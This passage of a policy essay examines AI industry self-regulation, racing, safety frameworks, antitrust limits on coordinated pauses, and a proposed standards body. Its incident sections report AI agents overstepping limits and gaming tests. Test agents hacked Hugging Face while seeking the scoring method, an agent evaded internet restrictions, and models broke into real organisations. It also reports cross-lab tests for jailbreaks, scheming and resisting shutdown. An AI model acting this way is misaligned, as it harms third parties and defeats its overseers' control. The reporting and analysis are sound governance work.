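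Google DeepMind followed in September. Stelling and colleagues noted that the third version of its framework allowed the company to weigh how much risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. The second version had no such provision. The company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed its stricter security standard but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

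Anthropic made the change that drew the most attention. Its earlier policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models whatever its rivals did, except that Anthropic could lower them if competitors lacked equivalents. In February 2026 the company replaced this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

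An appendix contains promises for three situations. The first two concern models that Anthropic calls highly capable because they cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
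| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second promise follows the strategy of a careful player in the stag hunt, who holds back as long as the others do. But the policy contains no promise to delay when rivals are close and one of them is careless, the situation in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the most risk-taking. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

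The condition about "all" competitors is also hard to meet. If Anthropic had five relevant rivals and thought each was 90 per cent likely, independently, to have strong safeguards, the chance that all five did would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of all five, it would need to be about 98 per cent sure of each. A single developer that publishes nothing can therefore release Anthropic from the promise.

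Anthropic's defenders had a serious case for its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

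In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, according to its list of changes (Anthropic 2026), though this reassures a rival less than a promise to pause would. By July Anthropic had stated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix did not cover.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six are the Forum's members. To make this comparison honestly, a company would need to know what a rival's model can do and whether its safeguards are weaker, and GovAI doubted that companies would always have this information. The Forum could supply it, but sharing under its agreement is voluntary.

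Clauses of this kind can also trigger one another. If two careful labs have safeguards rated 8 and 7 out of 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3, each careful lab could lower its safeguards towards 3 and argue that this added little to the existing danger. OpenAI's fourth condition would require it to stay above 3, but not to stay at 8. Stelling and colleagues cited researchers who feared this collective weakening. They also reported the Forum's opposing concern, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum has described the problem accurately but has not offered its members a solution.

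### Time for testing and a lead that kept changing

Public evidence about testing time comes mostly from insiders who spoke to journalists. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the month OpenAI added its clause on rivals, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4, and one recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

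OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, and a week of automated tests can cover more than a month of manual ones. But automation would not help with abilities that testers find only after becoming familiar with a model. The Forum has set no minimum for testing, so neither episode broke a shared rule.

In October 2024 Anthropic publicly extended the maximum interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. The new interval allows more time for each assessment but also lets a model change more between them.

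Meanwhile the leading companies were very close together on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. First place changed hands four times between March and August 2024, going from OpenAI to Anthropic in March, back to OpenAI in April, to Google at the start of August and back to OpenAI within two weeks. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the top two models on the same ranking had narrowed from 4.9 per cent in 2023 to 0.7 per cent in 2024. Votes measure popularity as well as ability, but a company whose lead may last two weeks has an obvious reason to shorten a six-month safety test. Cooperation had not visibly reduced that incentive.

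### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two close rivals, each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, whether jailbreaks worked on them, how often they invented facts, and whether they schemed. The Claude models did well on conflicting instructions but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In the factual accuracy tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

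Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulations where a model might flatter a deluded user, help someone cause harm, protect itself from being shut down or undermine human oversight. It judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Anthropic cautioned that it knew its own models better and that its tests might not treat both companies' models equally.

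Felstead cites the exercise as an example of joint safety testing. It gave each company direct evidence about the other, which raises trust in the stag hunt, and each published unflattering findings about both itself and its rival. The exercise had little bearing on release decisions, because both companies were already selling the models they tested. Neither promised to repeat it before a launch or to act on what the other found. The companies arranged it between themselves, without the Forum, which fits Felstead's preference for direct agreements in technical work.

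### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses of 2026

The clearest cases of companies slowing down came after accidents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of the model distributor Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

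OpenAI then paused internal activities involving Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, on 7 August until they met stricter security controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with this work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

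OpenAI also tightened its monitoring. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power the work required. That is a substantial burden for a company in a close race.

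After a short delay, OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the critical level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model with stronger safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. By the end of the month it had also shelved the planned October release of an improved version of Astra, according to a Reuters report of a Wall Street Journal article. Internal tests had shown that the improved model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

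On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. At the end of August, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted hacking tests run by outside partners and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its promises about competitors did not require either step. The promises to delay cover models that can automate AI research, whereas the pause followed a security failure.

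The Free Press Journal and Infosecurity Magazine describe the August measures as OpenAI's own decisions and mention no role for the Forum or the Partnership. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. The outside scrutiny came from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that are not industry coordination bodies. Forum members may have warned one another privately, but there is no public sign that this led anyone to pause.

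OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down at roughly the same time because each had learned something alarming about its own systems. In the worked example, bad news of this kind lowers what a lab expects to gain from rushing. Neither company made its pause depend on the other's, and their heads called publicly for joint pacing only afterwards.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to police themselves for much longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a program that required members to adopt codes of good practice. During the program's first decade, the association did not send outside inspectors to check compliance or expel members who fell short.

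In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They took the toxic releases that American plants had to report each year, weighted them by toxicity, and adjusted them for plant size and type. They then compared members of the programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, companies can join such a scheme for its reputation and leave the effort to others.

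In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside the scheme. In a companion study, they found that members had fewer accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that explains the difference, shared codes helped where companies already had their own reasons to be careful, but not where the harm fell on others.

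The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better record. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams that include staff from other operators spend many days at each plant and grade it. The institute does not publish the grades but shares them with the whole industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor result is embarrassing. Grades can also affect the cost of a plant's insurance.

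Rees thought that the federal regulator was essential to the institute's peer pressure, which worked better once everyone had seen what the regulator could do. The institute had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's directors, and senior executives soon left.

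The evidence for the nuclear institute is less rigorous than King and Lenox's. Rees relied largely on interviews and documents, and American plants became safer while federal regulation was also becoming stricter, so his study does not separate the institute's effect from that of regulation. The commission that President Obama appointed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill still found the example persuasive, and in *Deep Water* (2011) it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It also noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology in ways that nuclear utilities had not needed to.

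These cases suggest several conditions under which self-regulation works. The Forum meets few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inspects the members | Yes, including staff of other operators | No | No |
| Poor performers pay a price | Yes, with their peers and sometimes their insurers | Very little | None that the public can see |
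| A regulator can step in | Yes, by closing a plant | Under pollution law, but not to enforce the codes | To a limited extent, under new laws |
| One member's accident threatens all | Strongly | Somewhat | Possibly |
| Members compete for the same customers | Very little | Yes | Yes |

The role of regulators is changing. Companies can comply with part of the European Union's AI Act by following a code that requires a framework meeting set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. These fines have some of the effect of the penalty P in the worked example. However, they also give companies a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

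No study isolates the Forum's effect on how carefully its members develop AI. King and Lenox could compare many plants inside and outside a programme over several years, using emissions data that both groups had to report by law. The Forum has only six members, which include most of the largest American developers, so there are few similar outsiders to compare them with. Its guidance also appeared alongside the White House and Seoul commitments and new European and Californian laws, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs. No public dataset shows how long each company tested each model before release. If all developers, members or not, had to report that figure, a researcher could at least check whether testing time shrinks when a rival is about to launch.

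## Antitrust law and agreements to slow AI development, 2019 to 2026

Neither the Partnership nor the Forum asked its members to agree on how fast they would build more capable models. Antitrust law is the usual explanation. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that joint safety work had to comply with it, and Felstead recounts that in 2024 Anthropic asked the US government to clarify which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. Agreements to slow development are risky under American law, but shared tests and outside inspections are less so. Antitrust law therefore does little to explain why the Forum never inspected its members.

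### What the law forbids

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires some kind of agreement, so a company that decides by itself to hold back a product does not break it, even if its rivals independently do the same.

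Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without examining the effects in the particular case. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group.

Courts do not condemn every agreement between competitors outright. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's effects and give companies a chance to defend it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1984 to a limit on how many college football games could appear on television, because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have games to sell. It still struck the limit down.

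The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce antitrust law, but private parties bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. If a court found that an agreed delay had cost ten million subscribers $2 each a month for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. A promise from officials not to sue would not protect the companies from private suits.

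The same rules apply to companies that meet through a trade body, because an agreement among its members is still an agreement between competitors. Members can usually discuss technical matters such as attacks, flaws and testing methods. Discussing future prices, customers, product plans or release dates is much riskier, because each company could adjust its plans to suit the others without any explicit deal. Felstead points out that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer some of this information. Labs would learn more about how careful the others are from joint testing before release than from the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered models already released, but such testing is also more legally sensitive.

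### A shared flaw, a common test and an agreed delay

If a member of the Frontier Model Forum finds a jailbreak and tells the others, and each company decides how to fix its own models, the antitrust risk is very low because the exchange is technical and leaves everyone free to compete. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, compares this to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed it properly. Sharing warnings about distillation carries slightly more risk, because the warnings concern other companies that sell AI models. The same article advises companies to consider whether their cooperation could shut competitors out.

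Next, the members agree that every frontier model should take the same biological test before release, but each company decides for itself what to do about the result. A court would very probably apply the rule of reason here. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, guarantees that treatment for many research ventures and for standards bodies. If the participants notify the government, they can also limit their liability to the actual damage, which in the example above would be $120 million. The risk would grow if the members chose a test that only the richest companies could afford, or agreed not to deal with anyone who failed it.

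Suppose members of a coordination body agree not to release any model above a certain level of ability until the following spring. This would limit output, and a court might well condemn it outright. Good motives would probably not save it. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because the question under the rule of reason is whether a restraint helps or harms competition, and the society was arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A lab would be making much the same argument if it defended an agreed delay by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

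The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare limit on output. It adds that companies that promise to slow down together are in a much weaker position than companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetables. The labs could cite the football case to argue that there would be no market for very capable models without common safety rules, but that argument is untested.

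Legal risk can also make labs less willing to be careful. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab gets 6 if both labs are careful and 5 if it hurries while the other is careful. Suppose the labs can be careful together only through a formal agreement, and the risk of being sued over it lowers each lab's expected payoff from 6 to 5.5. Each lab then has to be 80 per cent sure that the other will be careful before it chooses care, up from 67 per cent. If the risk lowers the payoff by a full point, being careful is never better than hurrying, however much the labs trust each other.

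### Pauses triggered by a failed test

The most developed early plan for an agreed delay came from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
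4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers add safeguards.
5. The developers resume work when they have met certain safety thresholds.

The third step deals with racing. Suppose the leading lab is ten weeks ahead of its nearest rival and needs twelve weeks to make a model safe. If it pauses alone, it ends up two weeks behind. If the rival has to pause too, the leader keeps its ten-week lead, so it has less reason to hide a bad result or avoid looking for one. But this would worry a competition lawyer, because the required pause stops the rival from overtaking.

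Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What commits a lab to pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the labs | Considerable, because it looks like a joint limit on output |
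| Mutual auditor | Each lab's separate contract with the same auditor, who reports any lab's failure to the others | Still significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the labs would be obeying the law |

Companies can adopt the voluntary version whenever they like, but it does the least to reduce racing, since a lab that continues development faces only criticism. The required version is strong and lawful, but companies cannot create it. The mutual auditor is the most interesting of the four because it resembles an ordinary audit. Its legal weakness is that one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

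Felstead also applied the law to the clause in OpenAI's charter about helping a rival that is close to AGI. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and the resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output. Keeping the promise could therefore have been unlawful, though Felstead cautions that this would depend on the details. The Seoul commitments were probably safer, because each company promised to stop at thresholds it had set for itself and did not promise to stop when another company reached one.

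### Felstead's options for reform

Felstead doubts that most safety cooperation breaks the law. He expects joint testing, incident reports and shared test models to raise few serious concerns. Legal uncertainty could still discourage cooperation, because a company in a close race may decide that even a small chance of an investigation or lawsuit outweighs the benefit of working with a competitor.

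He suggests two changes to the law. The first would amend the research act, which does not protect agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products, by adding a narrow exception for pauses tied to specific safety triggers. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. The second would copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to do the same for information and assistance relating to a "frontier model risk".

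Regulators could act faster than Congress. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. One covered companies that together held no more than 20 per cent of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could substitute for it. The leading AI labs would struggle to qualify for either, so Felstead proposes a zone written for AI safety. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to a specific plan.

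Of these options, only the amended research act clearly covers a joint pause. The information-sharing bill might also cover one, but that is not its main purpose. Guidelines and letters describe what officials intend to do, so they do not bind private plaintiffs or, in practice, the next administration.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack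 Clark signed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

The employees wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wanted these tools because leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged no lab could realistically slow down alone. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

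The employees were right to look to government, since signatures alone would not restrain labs in a prisoner's dilemma. This was also legally safer. American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, though that protection does not cover agreements they make among themselves in the meantime.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for acting, according to Holland & Knight. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and the Hugging Face incident in July had exposed weak safeguards. He proposed three steps:

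| Step | What would happen | Does it need an agreement between competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Independent organisations such as METR would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and would report incidents | No, and Anthropic committed to it alone |
| Coordination in democratic countries | Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to development | Yes |
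| Global coordination | Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits and inspect one another's compliance | No, this is mainly a matter for states |

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. He envisioned coordination between companies as something like a checkpoint. For example, a model that could break into software at a given success rate would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer took it further. Companies might also limit their computing power, the kind of training they ran, or their use of AI to improve AI.

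Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and mentioned in a footnote that officials might mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) described the request as limited to certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

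Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call on the day he published it. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. He may have thought that the most useful steps were already lawful, and many are. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### The consumers' lawsuit

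In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September in a federal court in California, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of Section 1. They want triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial.

The complaint, as Stan describes it, relies on press reports and executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The alleged offer is Amodei's essay, and the alleged acceptance is Altman's response. The consumers do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and the sincerity of those concerns would not matter if a court condemned the agreement outright.

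The consumers have a serious argument, because heads of rival companies rarely say publicly that they should all improve their products more slowly. The consumers also stress that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to do anything. However, executives can share the view that their industry should slow down without having agreed to slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordination would need government support, which suggests he did not think it had begun. Lehane's several weeks of work could have concerned testing or security. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced by then followed failures in their own systems. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough and that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement.

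The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. These arguments may be good tactics, but they could make other companies more reluctant to ask officials what they are allowed to do.

### The case against an exemption

The main objection to an exemption is that it would protect the leading companies. If they could lawfully agree how quickly to improve their models, they could keep their lead while customers waited longer or paid more. They could also set safety requirements that a newcomer would find hard to meet. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

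FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made this argument on 15 September. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. The summary of Hanley and Rao's Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calls the request "a ruse".

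Vipra and Korinek had warned three years earlier that the few leading producers might use lobbying to keep others out. They proposed keeping the market open to newcomers and having regulators, not the producers, set safety standards.

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thought no new permission was necessary because existing law already covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the Antitrust Division, also thought existing law left enough room. He cited the 2014 statement on cyberattacks and offered a meeting to anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern.

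In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argued that companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggested.

### The case for an exemption

These officials are convincing on warnings and tests, but they say much less about the pace of development. Kanter is right that a company can make its own product safe without consulting anyone, but in a prisoner's dilemma it still does better by hurrying. Khan's position offers an answer, since heavy enough penalties under existing law would remove the need for an agreement to slow down. That depends on courts and agencies quickly penalising companies for dangerous models, and for the worst accidents a penalty after the event would come too late.

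Supporters of an exemption can also argue that the alternatives are blocked. A legal duty to pause would be safer than an agreement between companies, but Congress has not passed one. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal AI legislation. Official guidance would not stop private lawsuits, and the consumers filed theirs six days after Amodei's essay. If neither Congress nor the courts will allow a common pause, each lab must decide alone whether it can risk pausing.

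Careful drafting could partly answer the objection that an exemption would protect incumbents. The exemption could expire after a fixed period, apply only when a model failed a published test, require a public official to approve each pause, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Small companies and outside experts could help choose the test. A leading company would still benefit from a pause that began while it was ahead, and no drafting would remove that advantage entirely. Whether the advantage is acceptable in exchange for a pause depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

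Most of the specialists in the Chamber's November survey opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, including prompt answers to requests for business review letters. One thought that any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all. The arguments are useful, but the survey is a poor measure of opinion among specialists because the Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were.

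### Guidance and rulings by December 2026

The Justice Department and the FTC were already revising their general guidelines on collaboration when the dispute began, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (July 2026). In September Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The Chamber's specialists were still asking for guidance in mid-November, and by early December there was no public sign of any on pacing.

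The department did issue AI guidance on 3 December, but on a different subject. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) described it as advice to prosecutors on judging how well companies control the AI they build or use, though STL.News had not seen the full memorandum. The guidance came from a task force that Woodward co-leads. Ferguson's agency has also opened an investigation into leading AI companies, but over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

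In President Trump's voluntary accord with technology companies, signed on 29 September, competitors agreed to meet regularly and to establish safety standards. The government's encouragement does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that officials had known about their scheme, and the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse them. Using the meetings to agree on auditing methods is fairly safe legally, but using them to agree on release dates would be much riskier.

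The *Buist* case had no publicly reported ruling by early December either. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) listed the case in November among the quarter's new developments and reported that the president had nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Antitrust Division. The officials who decide on any guidance may therefore not be those who spoke in September.

### How far the law explains the bodies' silence

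Antitrust law is a good explanation for why AI companies have not jointly paused development. Any lawyer advising the Forum would have told it to avoid the subject, and a lawsuit was filed within days of the companies' leaders raising it.

Antitrust law is a poor explanation for much of what the bodies left undone. The Frontier Model Forum could have asked independent inspectors to check whether members followed its guidance, or published how many flaws its members had shared. It could also have recommended a minimum testing period for each company to adopt or reject, though a binding minimum would have carried more legal risk. American nuclear operators are also subject to the Sherman Act, and they inspect and grade one another, though they hardly compete. The law has also always allowed a company to pause by itself. The companies' bid for permission to slow down together became public only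 in 2026, three years after they founded the Forum. Before that, they probably had little wish to slow down, and a rival outside the Forum could have overtaken them if they had slowed.

By late 2026, critics were accusing the industry both of cooperating too little and of colluding. The consumers sued the companies, not the Forum or the Partnership, but three of the four defendants had helped found the Forum. Both accusations can be fair because they concern different activities. Companies could share more information and accept inspections without agreeing on anything that customers would notice.

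The two complaints are harder to reconcile over standards. A shared test that never delays a release is easy to defend in court but does little about racing. If the test delays releases, it starts to resemble a limit on output. The standards body planned in 2026 would face this difficulty the first time a member's model failed its test.

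## The plan for a standards body with testing and audits, 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the Forum's four founders, were planning another industry body. It would write rules for testing models before release and approve outside auditors, neither of which the Forum does. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI in July. A self-regulatory organisation is run by its own industry, sets rules for its members, and can examine and punish them.

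### The freeze on Anthropic's models

Events in June gave the labs a commercial reason to want outside testing. The US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Neither side had an established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first.

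Companies that had never agreed to a common test capable of delaying a release now had a reason to accept one. A required test might delay a product by a few weeks, but a lab can plan for it, whereas an improvised order can take a product off the market without warning.

The heads of the three labs all gave governments a central role, but they disagreed about who should be in charge, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In June OpenAI had also asked for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP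 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a body that would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
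2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weaknesses.
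5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them private, so that labs could not train models to pass them. It would need excellent researchers and a great deal of computing power, and industry would pay most of the substantial cost. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

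Testing by an outside body belongs on the "verified compliance" rung of the ladder described earlier, and the Forum has not reached that rung. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough, a step that belongs on the top rung.

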